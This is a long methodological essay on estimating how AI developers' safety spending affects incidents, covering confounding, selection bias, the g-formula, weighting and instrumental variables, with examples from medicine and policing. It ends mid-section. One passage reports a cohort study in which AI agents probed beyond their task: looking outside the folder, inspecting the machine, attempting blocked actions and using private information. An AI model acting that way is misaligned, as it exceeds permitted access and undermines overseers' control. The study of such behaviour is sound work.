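The most accurate measure of danger is therefore not always the best one to adjust for. Suppose a developer sets its budget using a rating with a noise variance of 1, and an outside laboratory later tests the same systems with a noise variance of 0.25. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, adjusting for the laboratory's test gives an estimate of −0.38, while adjusting for the developer's noisier rating gives the right answer. An analyst should look first for the documents that the people who set the budget read.

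### Where to find a risk proxy

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do under set conditions. Developers run many of them before release, so the scores usually have clear dates and exist for most models. They give little information about how a system will behave in ordinary work. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, note that agents built on the same model may behave differently, and that performance on pre-deployment tests may not predict behaviour in routine use. The scores also leave out who will use the system and what permissions it will have. Adding more tests may not help much, since the capability tests that Ren and colleagues examined correlated with one another and could easily miss the same things.

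Red-team findings come from people whom the developer pays to attack or misuse a system before customers can. They resemble real incidents more closely than a test score does, but the number of findings depends on how hard the team looked, and the safety budget pays for that work. Three serious flaws found in two weeks may indicate a more dangerous system than five flaws found in three months. The analyst therefore needs the hours worked as well as the findings, and should use only findings that the developer had before it set the budget under study.

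An internal risk rating is usually the closest record of perceived risk, but most ratings have only a few levels, and systems on the same level can differ greatly. For example, OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra could mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Some ratings also describe the risk that remains after safeguards, which makes them partly a result of the spending. Staff may have written others to justify a budget they had already agreed. Drafts and dated minutes can show whether the rating or the budget came first.

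### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for some of the variables in the files makes the estimate worse. The most common mistake is to adjust for a consequence of spending. If a developer spends money to clean up its training environments, and cleaner environments prevent incidents, comparing developers with equally clean environments removes that benefit from the estimate. Adjusting for safety test scores from after the spending, or for the number of flaws left at release, causes the same problem. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends avoiding such variables as a general rule, although Cinelli and colleagues show that a few of them do no harm.

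A variable's timing isn't enough to decide whether to adjust for it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* advises adjusting only for earlier variables that influence the treatment, the outcome or both. Cinelli and colleagues warn that adjusting for a variable that influences only the treatment can magnify any remaining confounding. Suppose half of Var(*u*) in the running example comes from the dates of funding rounds, which are unrelated to danger. Adjusting for those dates removes some of the harmless variation in spending but leaves the risk-driven part. With the good proxy (noise variance 0.25), the estimate worsens from −0.21 to −0.06. With no proxy, it worsens from +0.17 to +0.30. The funding dates may be useful as an instrument rather than a control.

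Adjusting for an earlier variable can also create confounding where there was none. For example, political scrutiny might increase both a developer's safety spending and its press coverage, while a hidden flaw causes both incidents and press coverage. Even if scrutiny and the flaw are unrelated overall, among developers with equally heavy coverage, those under little scrutiny are more likely to have the flaw, since something else must explain their coverage. Adjusting for coverage would then link low spending to incidents, even if spending had no effect.

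### Incidents missing from the sample

Restricting the data can bias an estimate in the same way as adjusting for the wrong variable. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins trace many forms of selection bias to one structure, in which the analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables. One is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

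Public incident records fit this description, because a system can enter them either because it is dangerous or because its developer monitors it closely. Suppose that half of 400 systems are dangerous and half have high safety spending, with no relationship between the two. A system enters a database if it is dangerous or if its developer spends enough on monitoring to notice and report minor faults, as only the high spenders do. The database then contains 300 systems. All 100 from low spenders are dangerous, compared with 100 of the 200 from high spenders, so spending appears to halve the danger even though it has no effect.

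Selection is a serious concern in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), one of the few statistical studies that relate developers' and deployers' practices to AI incidents. The study used automated text analysis to search 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from 2020 to 2026, for signs of compliance with several sets of rules. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the other 456, a ratio of 16.5 that the study rounds to 17.

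Mumtaz and colleagues warn against reading the ratio as the effect of monitoring. Organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix before the public hears of them. The second problem could be large. Suppose companies detect 100 incidents and handle half of them well. If they publicise 20 of the 50 they handled well and 3 of the 50 they handled badly, 87% of the publicised incidents will have been handled well, compared with 50% of all the incidents they detected.

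The coding inflates the ratio too. Mumtaz and colleagues used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence of compliance with the monitoring requirement, so internal detection partly predicts itself. Under a voluntary American framework, for which they also counted corrections, disclosures and withdrawals, the shares were 95.8% and 58.1%, a ratio of only 1.65. The study also did not measure whether monitored systems caused less harm, so it cannot show that compliance made them safer.

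Adjusting for the sector or the severity of the incidents would not fix this, because it would not recover the missing incidents. The remedy is to start with a list of all the systems in use, including those that never had an incident, and follow them forward.

### A cohort of AI agents

Jiang and Colditz did this on a small scale. They used a cohort design, borrowed from medicine, in which researchers enrol a defined group of people, record their habits and wait to see who falls ill. Their cohort was 200 AI agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment, for a total of 3,600 task runs, and none dropped out.

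The exposure was curiosity, defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't require. The agents knew which files they needed, but nobody told them to open or avoid the rest. The outcome was probing, which included looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine, attempting a blocked action or using private information found along the way. Fixed rules applied to the agents' logs identified curiosity in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%. Labels from a second language model matched those from the rules on more than 98% of tasks for both behaviours.

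Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model, the task and the command number, which measures how far into the task an agent had got, because each could influence both curiosity and probing. Some models may wander more than others, some tasks may offer more temptation, and an agent that has issued many commands has had more chances to do both. Jiang and Colditz counted curiosity only if it came before the probing. After adjustment, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when an agent had been curious earlier in the same task as when it had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about 25% of probing events (interval 5% to 38%).

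A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 tasks each. Agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 for each standard deviation of checking (interval 0.67 to 0.98). If the link is causal, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would have prevented about 7% of the wrong or missing answers (interval 0% to 14%).

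The confidence intervals account for chance but not for unmeasured confounding, which Jiang and Colditz acknowledge they can't rule out. For example, each agent kept a notebook from task to task, and notes about exploring the system might have encouraged both curiosity and probing. In that case, locking the extra files would prevent little probing. The main text also gives only adjusted odds ratios, so readers can't see how much the adjustment changed them. Jiang and Colditz present the results as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence about deployed agents.

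Neither behaviour is a form of safety spending, but a developer could follow its own agents in the same way, with an extra monitor or a stricter permission rule as the exposure. Unlike researchers running cohort studies of smokers, the developer could also randomize the exposure, by locking the files for a random half of the agents.

### When early spending changes later spending

A developer spends early, sees whether a warning sign appears, such as a near miss or a bad test result, and then decides how much to spend next. The analyst has a reason to adjust for the warning because it is a confounder for the later spending: it leads to more spending and also signals danger. But the warning is also a consequence of the early spending, so adjusting for it can bias the estimate of the early spending's effect.

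In a hypothetical example, developers assign early safety spending to half of 2,000 systems without regard to risk. Early spending cuts the chance of a warning from 0.6 to 0.3. Developers add later spending with a probability of 0.8 after a warning and 0.2 otherwise. After a warning, the chance of an incident is 0.5 without later spending and 0.3 with it. If there was no warning, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

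| Early spending | Warning | Systems with later spending (incidents) | Systems without later spending (incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 240 (72) | 60 (30) |
| Yes | No | 140 (14) | 560 (112) |
| No | Yes | 480 (144) | 120 (60) |
| No | No | 80 (8) | 320 (64) |

The naive comparison is between the 380 systems that had spending in both periods and the 440 that had none. Their incident rates are 22.6% (86 of 380) and 28.2% (124 of 440), so spending seems to reduce the risk by about 6 percentage points. A warning was the usual reason for later spending, so most of the 380 had a warning and most of the 440 did not.

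Holding the warning fixed does not solve the problem, because it leaves out the effect of early spending, which works entirely by preventing warnings. The difference between always spending and never spending is −0.20 among systems with a warning and −0.10 among those without one, or −0.145 when weighted by the overall share of warnings. All of this reduction comes from later spending.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes another danger of holding such a variable fixed. If hidden flaws cause both warnings and incidents, a system that triggered a warning despite early spending is more likely to have a flaw than one that triggered a warning without it. Early spending could then look harmful. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines the same dilemma for comparisons of changes over time and concludes that both including and dropping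 the variable are hard to justify, because either choice effectively assumes that the variable was not a problem.

### Robins's g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. His g-formula calculates the risk under a spending plan by letting warnings occur as often as they would under that plan:

risk = Σ P(incident | early spending, warning status, later spending) × P(warning status | early spending).

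The sum runs over the two possibilities, a warning and no warning. The probability of later spending doesn't appear, because the plan fixes it. If every system had spending in both periods, 30% would have a warning and the risk would be

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16.

With no spending in either period, 60% would have a warning, and the risk would be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The true effect of always spending is therefore −0.22, nearly four times the naive estimate. The calculation works for mixed plans as well.

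| Spending | Incident rate in the records | Risk by the g-formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% | 38% |
| Early only | 22.9% | 29% |
| Later only | 27.1% | 22% |
| Both periods | 22.6% | 16% |

Later spending alone is more effective than early spending alone, but it looks slightly worse in the records. A manager who used the raw figures to decide which to cut would cut the later spending.

The g-formula remains valid even if a hidden flaw causes both warnings and incidents, as long as the flaw affects later spending only through the warnings. It fails if managers also responded to unrecorded worries.

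### Marginal structural models

The same answer comes from weighting. A marginal structural model describes the average outcome that would follow from each spending plan, and the analyst estimates it by weighting every system by the inverse of the probability of its spending. Of the 380 systems that had spending in both periods, the 240 with a warning count as 1.25 each and the 140 without one count as 5 each. They then represent 300 systems with a warning and 700 without, the proportions that early spending produces. Their weighted incidents number 90 + 70 = 160 out of 1,000, which is the same 0.16. Applying the weights to the 440 systems without any spending gives 380 out of 1,000. (Early spending was as likely as not, so its probability doesn't change the comparison.)

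The results can be written as an equation with one term for each period and one for the combination:

risk = 0.38 − 0.09 × early − 0.16 × later + 0.03 × early × later,

where "early" and "later" are 1 if the spending took place and 0 if it didn't. The last term is positive because later spending prevents fewer incidents when early spending has already prevented some of the warnings.

An analyst who uses the g-formula has to model how warnings arise, while one who uses weighting has to model how developers set their budgets. Budgeting may be easier to model because developers keep written records of it. If the two methods give different estimates, at least one of the models is probably wrong.

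Weights multiply over time, which limits how long a history the method can handle. If a developer's decision in each of four quarters had a probability of 0.2, its system would count as 625 systems, and that one system's outcome could determine the whole estimate. Analysts usually replace the 1 in each numerator with the probability of the decision given only earlier spending and the system's starting characteristics. Hernán and colleagues used these stabilised weights for their main result, and found that unstabilised weights gave almost the same estimate with a confidence interval 30% wider.

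Their study shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Doctors in the 1980s and early 1990s tended to give zidovudine, an early HIV drug, to men whose immune systems were failing, and the drug affected the blood counts that doctors used to decide on treatment. Among 2,178 HIV-positive men, those taking zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model that also accounted for later changes in their health gave a ratio of 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), suggesting that the drug reduced deaths.

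Edmonds, Yotebieng and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy*, found a similar pattern among 790 children with HIV in Kinshasa, 619 of whom started a newer combination treatment.

| Method | Death rate with treatment relative to no treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.38 | 0.84–2.27 |
| Adjustment for health at the start | 0.73 | 0.41–1.31 |
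| The same, holding later symptoms and blood counts fixed | 0.67 | 0.37–1.21 |
| Marginal structural model, also corrected for missed visits | 0.25 | 0.06–0.95 |

The last interval is wide because only 80 children died, and records of AI incidents will often contain no more cases than that. The estimate is still credible, partly because an American study of children that used a similar method had found a ratio of 0.24.

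Ordinary methods can overstate a benefit as well as understate it. In an invented dataset that Naimi and colleagues used, the true effect of always treating patients was an increase of 50 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood. The plain comparison gave 60.9 and adjustment gave 42.6.

Outside medicine, the evidence is thinner. *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (2012) treats an election campaign as a series of decisions that respond to events, much as safety budgets do. Using American statewide elections from 2000 to 2006, it found that negative advertising helped challengers and candidates for open seats, contrary to earlier research. Workplace studies face a different form of the feedback, because workers in poor health tend to leave and so avoid further exposure. Buckley, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Evolving Methods for Inference in the Presence of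 Healthy Worker Survivor Bias*, note that this can shrink or reverse the estimated harm. Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers with his method and found that arsenic had increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, which standard methods had failed to detect.

AI records could contain a similar bias. If developers withdraw their most problematic systems early, those systems accumulate little safety spending. High cumulative spending will then look protective partly because only the safer systems lasted long enough to receive it.

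### Outcomes that spending could not change

A negative control can show that the records omit a reason for a budget, though no statistical test can prove that they include every reason. A negative control is an outcome that the spending could not have affected but the suspected confounder would. If spending still predicts that outcome after adjustment, something is wrong with the adjustment. In a well-known example from studies of flu vaccination, vaccinated older people were less likely to die even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them. This suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

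Suppose the spending under study pays for filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. The filters should not affect how often coding agents break into other computer systems, but a more capable model may be more dangerous in both ways. If developers that spend more on the filters also have more break-ins by their agents after adjustment for recorded risk, the risk measure probably omits part of the danger.

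In the running example with the good proxy, a negative control that rises with underlying risk exactly as incidents do would have a coefficient of +0.29 on spending. Subtracting this from the estimate of −0.21 gives the true effect of −0.50. The correction is exact only because the negative control and incidents depend equally on the hidden risk. If the negative control were half as sensitive to it, the coefficient would be +0.14 and the corrected estimate −0.36. A negative control is therefore more useful for detecting bias than for measuring its size.

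Each suspected confounder needs its own control. Break-ins by coding agents might indicate hidden danger, and billing errors might indicate how careful a developer is in general. If developers with large safety budgets also send fewer incorrect invoices, good management may partly explain their incident records.

Another check is whether next quarter's spending predicts this quarter's incidents after adjustment. Later spending can't prevent earlier incidents, so if it does predict them, either the incidents triggered the spending or both had a cause missing from the records. However, a developer that planned a spending increase in advance might already have changed its behaviour, which could also explain the prediction.

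A reassuring result requires enough data. If the records contain only a dozen break-ins, finding no relationship with spending is almost worthless, because even a strong relationship could go unnoticed. The detection rate also matters, because a larger filter team may find more break-ins, which would raise the recorded number even if the adjustment for risk were perfect.

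## Using instrumental variables

Adjusting for recorded risk fails when developers respond to dangers missing from the records. An analyst can instead estimate the effect of safety spending without measuring risk by using an instrument, which is something that changes spending for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the date a funding round happens to close. If developers whose rounds close early spend more on safety and then have fewer incidents than those whose rounds close late, the extra spending is the likely reason, provided the closing date affects incidents in no other way.

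### Four conditions

A usable instrument must change safety spending (relevance). It must be unrelated to underlying risk and to every other outside cause of incidents (independence). It must not affect incidents except through safety spending (the exclusion restriction), and it must not raise some developers' spending while lowering others' (monotonicity).

Funding dates could fail as an instrument in three ways. Investors may fund the developers with the most capable models first, so the developers funded early would also be the ones facing greater danger. The new money may also pay for a larger training run, which would affect incidents other than through safety spending. And new investors might press one developer to cut its safety budget and launch sooner, while other developers use the money to hire safety staff.

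The analyst can use the records to check whether an instrument changes spending, and can partly check independence by testing whether developers with early and late rounds had similar risk ratings beforehand. No data can prove that the instrument affects incidents only through spending, so the analyst has to argue this from knowledge of how the companies work.

### The ratio estimate

In the running example, the true effect is −0.5 and the plain slope is +0.17. Let *Z* be the instrument, with a variance of 1, and let each unit of it raise spending by *p*. The two equations become

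*S* = *aR* + *pZ* + *w*,

*Y* = *gR* − *bS* + *e*,

where *w* collects the remaining reasons for spending more or less. Because *Z* is unrelated to *R*, *w* and *e*, its covariance with spending is *p*, and its covariance with incidents is −*b* × *p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

Cov(*Z*, *Y*) ÷ Cov(*Z*, *S*) = −*bp* ÷ *p* = −*b*.

Underlying risk has dropped out of the estimate, although nobody measured it. If *p* is 0.5, the instrument accounts for 0.25 of the 0.5 variance in *u*, or half. A one-unit increase in the instrument raises spending by $5 million and lowers incidents by 0.25 per million hours, so the ratio is −0.5 incidents per million hours for each $10 million spent, which is the true effect.

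For a yes-or-no instrument, the ratio is the difference in average incidents divided by the difference in average spending. Gandal and colleagues estimated such a ratio for Israeli firms. Analysts who also want control variables usually use two-stage least squares, which first predicts spending from the instrument and the controls, and then regresses incidents on the predicted spending and the controls.

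Suppose the instrument also changes incidents directly, by *d* per unit. The estimate becomes −*b* + *d*/*p*, so even a small direct effect can cause a large bias when the instrument barely changes spending.

| Shift in spending per unit of the instrument | Valid instrument | Also lowers incidents directly by 0.1 | Also raises incidents directly by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
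| 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

A slight correlation between *Z* and underlying risk, *R*, biases the estimate similarly. If the correlation is 0.1, the estimate is −0.33 when *p* is 0.5 and −0.17 when *p* is 0.2. All but one of these flawed estimates have the correct sign, unlike the plain slope. But an analyst with real records doesn't know how large the flaw is, and a direct effect of 0.4 in the harmful direction would make the estimate positive even with the stronger instrument.

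### Whose spending the instrument changes

The running example assumes that safety spending works equally well everywhere. If it doesn't, the ratio describes only the developers whose spending the instrument changes, because a developer whose budget would be the same at any value of the instrument adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved this in 1994 for a yes-or-no treatment, and called the effect that the ratio estimates a local average treatment effect.

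When spending varies in amount, the instrumental variables estimate weights each developer's effect by how much the instrument changes its spending. Suppose half of the developers are small and half are large, and a one-unit increase in the instrument raises spending by 0.8 at the small developers and 0.2 at the large ones. If the effect of spending is −0.3 at the small developers and −1.0 at the large ones, the estimate is −0.44, while the simple average across developers is −0.65. The estimate would be of little use to a regulator interested mainly in the largest companies.

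Monotonicity matters because the estimate can have the wrong sign if the instrument raises some developers' safety budgets and lowers others'. Suppose news of government support for safety research leads 30% of developers to switch from a small safety budget to a large one, and leads 10% to switch from large to small because they expect others to do the work. A large budget prevents 0.5 incidents at each developer in the first group and 2 at each developer in the second. The news then raises average incidents by 0.05 per developer and the share of developers with large budgets by 20 percentage points. The estimate is the ratio of these changes, +0.25, which implies that large budgets cause incidents even though they prevent them at every developer whose budget changed.

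### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely changes spending is called weak. It magnifies small flaws and provides very little information. If luck has a variance of 1, detecting the effect of −0.5 with 80% power takes about 250 developer-quarters when the instrument shifts spending by 0.5. Ten developers would produce that many in a little over six years. With a shift of 0.2, it takes about 1,570 developer-quarters, or 39 years. With a perfect measure of risk, it would have taken 63 developer-quarters.

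Analysts judge an instrument's strength by regressing spending on it and calculating the F-statistic, which compares the variation that the instrument explains with what chance would produce. With 100 independent developer-quarters, the expected F is about 21 for a shift of 0.5 and about 4 for a shift of 0.2. For years the rule of thumb was that an F above 10 is good enough. In 2022 David Lee, Justin McCrary, Marcelo Moreira and Jack Porter showed that, with one instrument, the usual 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to be reliable only if F exceeds about 105. Joshua Angrist and Michal Kolesár have argued that this is too pessimistic for most applications, because the usual interval is badly unreliable only when confounding is extreme, but an analyst of safety spending can't rule that out in advance.

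A test that Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949 avoids the dispute because it is valid however weak the instrument is. The analyst proposes a value for the effect, say −0.8, and removes that effect from the incident rates by adding 0.8 × *S* to *Y*. If −0.8 is correct, the remainder consists of risk and luck and should be unrelated to the instrument. The 95% confidence interval contains every proposed value that passes this test.

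Suppose the covariances in a sample of 100 developer-quarters equal their true values. With a shift of 0.5, the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −1.34 to −0.04. With a shift of 0.2, the Anderson–Rubin test rejects only values between about +0.9 and +2.9, so the data are consistent with a protective effect of any size. The usual interval runs from −1.89 to +0.89, which misleadingly puts a limit on that size. It is good practice to report an Anderson–Rubin interval and an F-statistic that allows for repeated observations of the same developer.

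### Elections and police hiring

Researchers who study policing face the same problem and have used instruments for decades. *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police* (Levitt, 1997) cites a survey of 22 comparisons across cities, 18 of which found either no relationship or more crime where there were more police. Detroit had twice as many officers per resident as Omaha and more than four times as much violent crime.

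Levitt used the timing of elections for mayor and governor as his instrument. Politicians who want to look tough on crime have a reason to hire officers before a vote. Mayors control most city police departments, and governors can influence hiring through state aid. In 59 large American cities from 1970 to 1992, the number of officers per resident grew by about 2% in election years and not at all in other years.

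Election dates are fixed in advance, so a crime wave can't cause them. The exclusion assumption is weaker, because a government seeking re-election might also spend more on schools and welfare or try to stimulate the economy, and any of these could affect crime. Levitt controlled for unemployment and for state and local spending on education and welfare. These controls would not capture an election's effect on how existing officers work or how readily they record crimes.

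The results are elasticities, the percentage change in crime when the number of police rises by 1%. For violent crime, comparing levels gave +0.28, comparing year-to-year changes gave −0.27, and the election instrument gave −1.39, with a standard error of 0.55. For property crime, the instrument gave −0.38, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The pattern fitted the theory that hiring more police in response to crime had hidden their benefit.

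The statistical support for that pattern did not last. *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (McCrary, 2019) reproduces a correction that McCrary first published in 2002. Levitt had analysed seven types of crime together and meant to give more weight to those with steadier rates, but a mistake in his program did the opposite. Murder, whose rate varies most from year to year, received the most weight, and its estimate appeared to be the most precise.

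| Elasticity (standard error) | As published | With correct weights | With correct weights and new mayoral election dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −3.05 (0.91) | −3.03 (2.03) | −2.69 (2.07) |
| All violent crime | −1.39 (0.55) | −0.79 (0.61) | −0.66 (0.65) |
| All property crime | −0.38 (0.83) | 0.00 (0.34) | 0.11 (0.43) |

With the correct weights, none of the estimates differed significantly from zero or from the ordinary regression estimates. The 95% interval for violent crime ran from −2.0 to 0.4. The published tables contained a clue to the mistake. Crimes with large standard errors in the ordinary regression should also have had large ones with the instrument, but they had small ones.

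The instrument was still weak with the correct weights. Elections explained only about 2% of the growth in police numbers, and the F-statistics for Levitt's election variables were between 5 and 6. McCrary collected new dates for the mayoral elections. These dates predicted hiring slightly better, but the standard errors grew. He concluded that the electoral cycle in police hiring was real but too small to reveal the effect of police on crime.

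Levitt had acknowledged the weakness and tried to reduce it by letting the effect of elections on hiring differ by city size or by region, which turned two instruments into many. Using many weak instruments tends to pull an estimate towards the ordinary regression estimate, because some of them will match the confounded part of spending by chance. His published elasticity for violent crime moved from −1.39 to −0.90 with city-size instruments and to −0.65 with regional ones, while the standard error fell from 0.55 to 0.25. A method less prone to this bias gave −1.16 with the regional instruments. The weighting error affects these figures too, but an analyst who adds weak instruments to gain precision should expect a similar shift towards the ordinary regression estimate.

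### Later policing studies

Other researchers looked for stronger instruments. The table is based on a comparison in Chalfin and McCrary's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), with their own estimate in the last row.

| Instrument | Data | Violent crime | Murder | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, corrected weights | 59 cities, 1970–1992 | −0.79 (0.61) | −3.03 (2.03) | 0.00 (0.34) |
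| Number of firefighters | 122 cities, 1975–1995 | −0.44 (0.23) | −0.91 (0.33) | −0.50 (0.24) |
| Federal grants for hiring police | 2,074 cities, 1990–2001 | −0.99 (0.33) | −0.84 (0.47) | −0.26 (0.16) |
| State sales tax | 51 states, 1970–2000 | −1.13 (0.74) | −2.73 (1.31) | −2.18 (0.93) |
| A second count of police | 242 cities, 1960–2010 | −0.34 (0.10) | −0.67 (0.24) | −0.17 (0.06) |

Every estimate for violent crime is negative, so it is hard to argue that police have no effect. The estimates differ in size by a factor of three, and sampling error could account for much of the difference. They also apply to different cities. Estimates based on hiring grants apply to cities that take up federal money, and those based on sales tax apply to cities where police budgets depend on tax receipts.

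Chalfin and McCrary use instruments to address a different problem, measurement error. The FBI's figures show New York losing almost a quarter of its officers in 2003 and regaining most of them the next year, but the city's internal records show no such drop. Random errors in a measure of police numbers pull the estimated effect of police towards zero. To correct for this, Chalfin and McCrary took a second measure from a Census Bureau survey, used each measure as an instrument for the other, and combined the two estimates. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the measures are correlated only because of real changes in police numbers. The instruments were strong, with F-statistics above 140. The corrected elasticity for violent crime was −0.34, compared with −0.12 from an ordinary regression on the FBI's figures.

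This method doesn't correct for the bias that arises when cities hire police because they expect more crime. Chalfin and McCrary acknowledge this, and argue that any remaining bias would make the true effect larger than their estimate. When they restricted their data to 1990–2001, they estimated −0.83 for violent crime, close to the −0.99 estimated from hiring grants in the same years. Bad data may therefore explain more of the old puzzle than crime-driven hiring does, at least for changes from one year to the next.

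The same correction could mislead an analyst of AI developers. Suppose recording errors in the running example have a variance of 1.5, as large as the variance of true spending. The plain slope falls from +0.17 to +0.08. Using a second, independent record of spending, such as staff timesheets alongside the finance ledger, would restore the slope to +0.17, but it would still be misleading because of confounding.

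The most useful later evidence comes from police hiring grants. Police departments choose whether to apply, and worried departments may be more likely to do so. Weisburst (2019), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, controlled for the decision to apply in data on nearly 7,000 municipalities, and found that 10% more police reduced violent crime by 13% and property crime by 7%. Mello (2019), in *More COPS, less crime*, compared cities that scored just above and below the cutoff for a grant in 2009, when a federal stimulus law raised the grant programme's funding to $1 billion. According to Zidar (2018), in *Discussion of Mello (2018)*, a conference response to an earlier draft, the average grant increased police numbers by 6%, and each additional officer prevented 4.3 violent crimes and 15.4 property crimes.

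### Grants earmarked for safety

The five instruments proposed here for AI developers are untested. Grants are the most similar to those used in the policing research. A government or foundation could pay developers to do extra safety work. If chance or a funder's budget limit decided which of several similar applicants won, the award would change spending for reasons unrelated to danger.

The grants are too small to work well as an instrument at the largest companies. If Anthropic's safety research used computing power worth several hundred million dollars in half a year, as the rough calculation from its 2026 accounts suggests, the effect of a $2 million grant would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in its budget. The estimate would therefore mostly describe small developers. Grants may also replace some of a winner's own safety spending, so the analyst should measure total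 safety spending after the award.

Grants could affect incidents other than through safety spending. A funder may require audits, which raise the detection rate, or introduce recipients to outside experts. It may also pick the applicants with the best safety teams, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. The analyst would need every application, including the rejected ones, with its score, the applicant's recorded risk at the time, and several quarters of spending and incident data before and after the decision.

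### Compute prices

When computing power becomes cheaper, a developer can run more safety experiments and more monitoring, but it can also train larger models and serve more customers. Gan models these as three uses of the same chips, so a change in price would probably affect all three. Larger models may be more dangerous, and additional customers increase exposure, so the price can affect risk other than through safety investment, which breaks the exclusion restriction.

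The bias could easily reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose that, in the running example, a fall in prices raises safety spending by 0.5 and increases capability work enough to add 0.3 incidents per million hours. The estimate would be −0.5 + 0.3/0.5 = +0.1. A second instrument could in principle separate the effects of safety work and capability work if it moved them in different proportions from the first, but the analyst would need both instruments to be valid.

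Prices may not affect spending much. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, demand for computing power has historically exceeded capacity, so availability may matter more than price. Developers also face similar market prices at any given time, so the effect of a price change would be hard to separate from the effects of whatever else changed in the industry that quarter. Differences in when developers' long-term supply contracts expire would help, if the developers had signed those contracts before the relevant risks emerged.

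A narrower version seems more promising. According to the same filing, Anthropic could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If a developer gave its safety team chips that were unsuitable for training or for serving customers, safety work would grow without a matching increase in capability work. To study this, an analyst would need contract dates, delivery records and a log of how computing power was used, and would have to show that the safety team got the chips because they were left over.

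### A parent company's finances

Some developers belong to a larger business, such as Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a bad year for advertising could reduce the developer's safety budget even though its models had become no less dangerous. Owen Lamont similarly found in 1997 that American oil companies cut investment in their non-oil subsidiaries after the oil price collapsed in 1986.

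But a parent company short of money rarely cuts only safety. It may also cut capability research, which would reduce incidents, or press the subsidiary to release products sooner, which would increase them. The parent's profits may also depend on the AI products, so that a serious incident reduces both revenue and the safety budget. Using only profits from business lines unrelated to AI would reduce this last problem.

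An analyst could refine this approach by using the growth of a department unrelated to models, such as facilities management, as a sign of how generous the company's budget was that year, much as the policing studies used the number of firefighters. That growth would still reflect general prosperity, which affects capability research too. The analyst would need the parent's accounts by business line, its transfers to the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's budgets for safety and capability work. Only a handful of developers have such a parent, so even complete accounts would provide few independent cases.

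### The supply of safety researchers

A developer that wants to expand its safety team may be unable to find people. If a training programme produces a large graduating class one year, developers that have usually recruited from it can hire more. A work visa lottery would come closer to an experiment, because chance would decide which of a developer's chosen recruits could start.

The analyst should measure safety investment here in staff time rather than money. When researchers are scarce, salaries rise, and a developer may spend more while getting less work done. An increase in the supply of researchers could therefore raise hours and lower spending. Using staff time does mean that the analyst estimates the effect of an extra researcher rather than an extra dollar.

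Many safety researchers can also do capability research, so some recruits would make models more powerful. A growing programme may publish methods that developers use without hiring anyone. Departures are a particularly poor instrument because researchers sometimes leave over worries about risks the analyst can't observe. An analyst would need data on job offers, visa results, start dates and each person's work. A lottery affecting ten hires at a company with hundreds of safety staff would be a weak instrument, so this approach also suits smaller developers.

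### Insurance terms

Insurers could change safety spending by charging careful developers less or by requiring particular precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers have used in other industries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The list shows why policy terms would usually make a bad instrument. Insurers set premiums according to each customer's risk, so a demanding policy may simply be a sign that the developer is dangerous.

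Insurers also monitor their customers, coach them and sometimes pay for safety research, any of which could change recorded incidents without changing the developer's spending. Insurance could also lead one developer to spend more to qualify for a lower premium, while another might spend less because the insurer will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

Changes that start with the insurer are more plausible instruments. If hurricane losses forced an insurer to raise prices for all customers, AI developers would face higher premiums for reasons unrelated to their models. They might then buy less cover and take more care, but they would also lose some of the insurer's monitoring, so the exclusion restriction would remain doubtful. The analyst would need records of quotes, refusals and signed policies, and the insurer's reasons for each change in terms.

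Such a study also needs developers with different insurers, or with policies that renew at different times. Trout argues that a single specialised insurer, preferably one owned by the developers it covers, would do most to reduce catastrophic risk. If such an insurer changed its terms for every developer on the same day, there would be no unaffected developers for comparison.

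## Using legal changes, thresholds and pauses

A law that applies only to some AI developers leaves the others as a comparison group. Several AI laws now make this distinction, and in 2026 two leading companies paused part of their training. An analyst might treat these laws and pauses as natural experiments, but they usually respond to danger, like safety spending does, so the estimates can still be biased.

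### Comparing two changes

Suppose a new law requires some developers to do more safety work.

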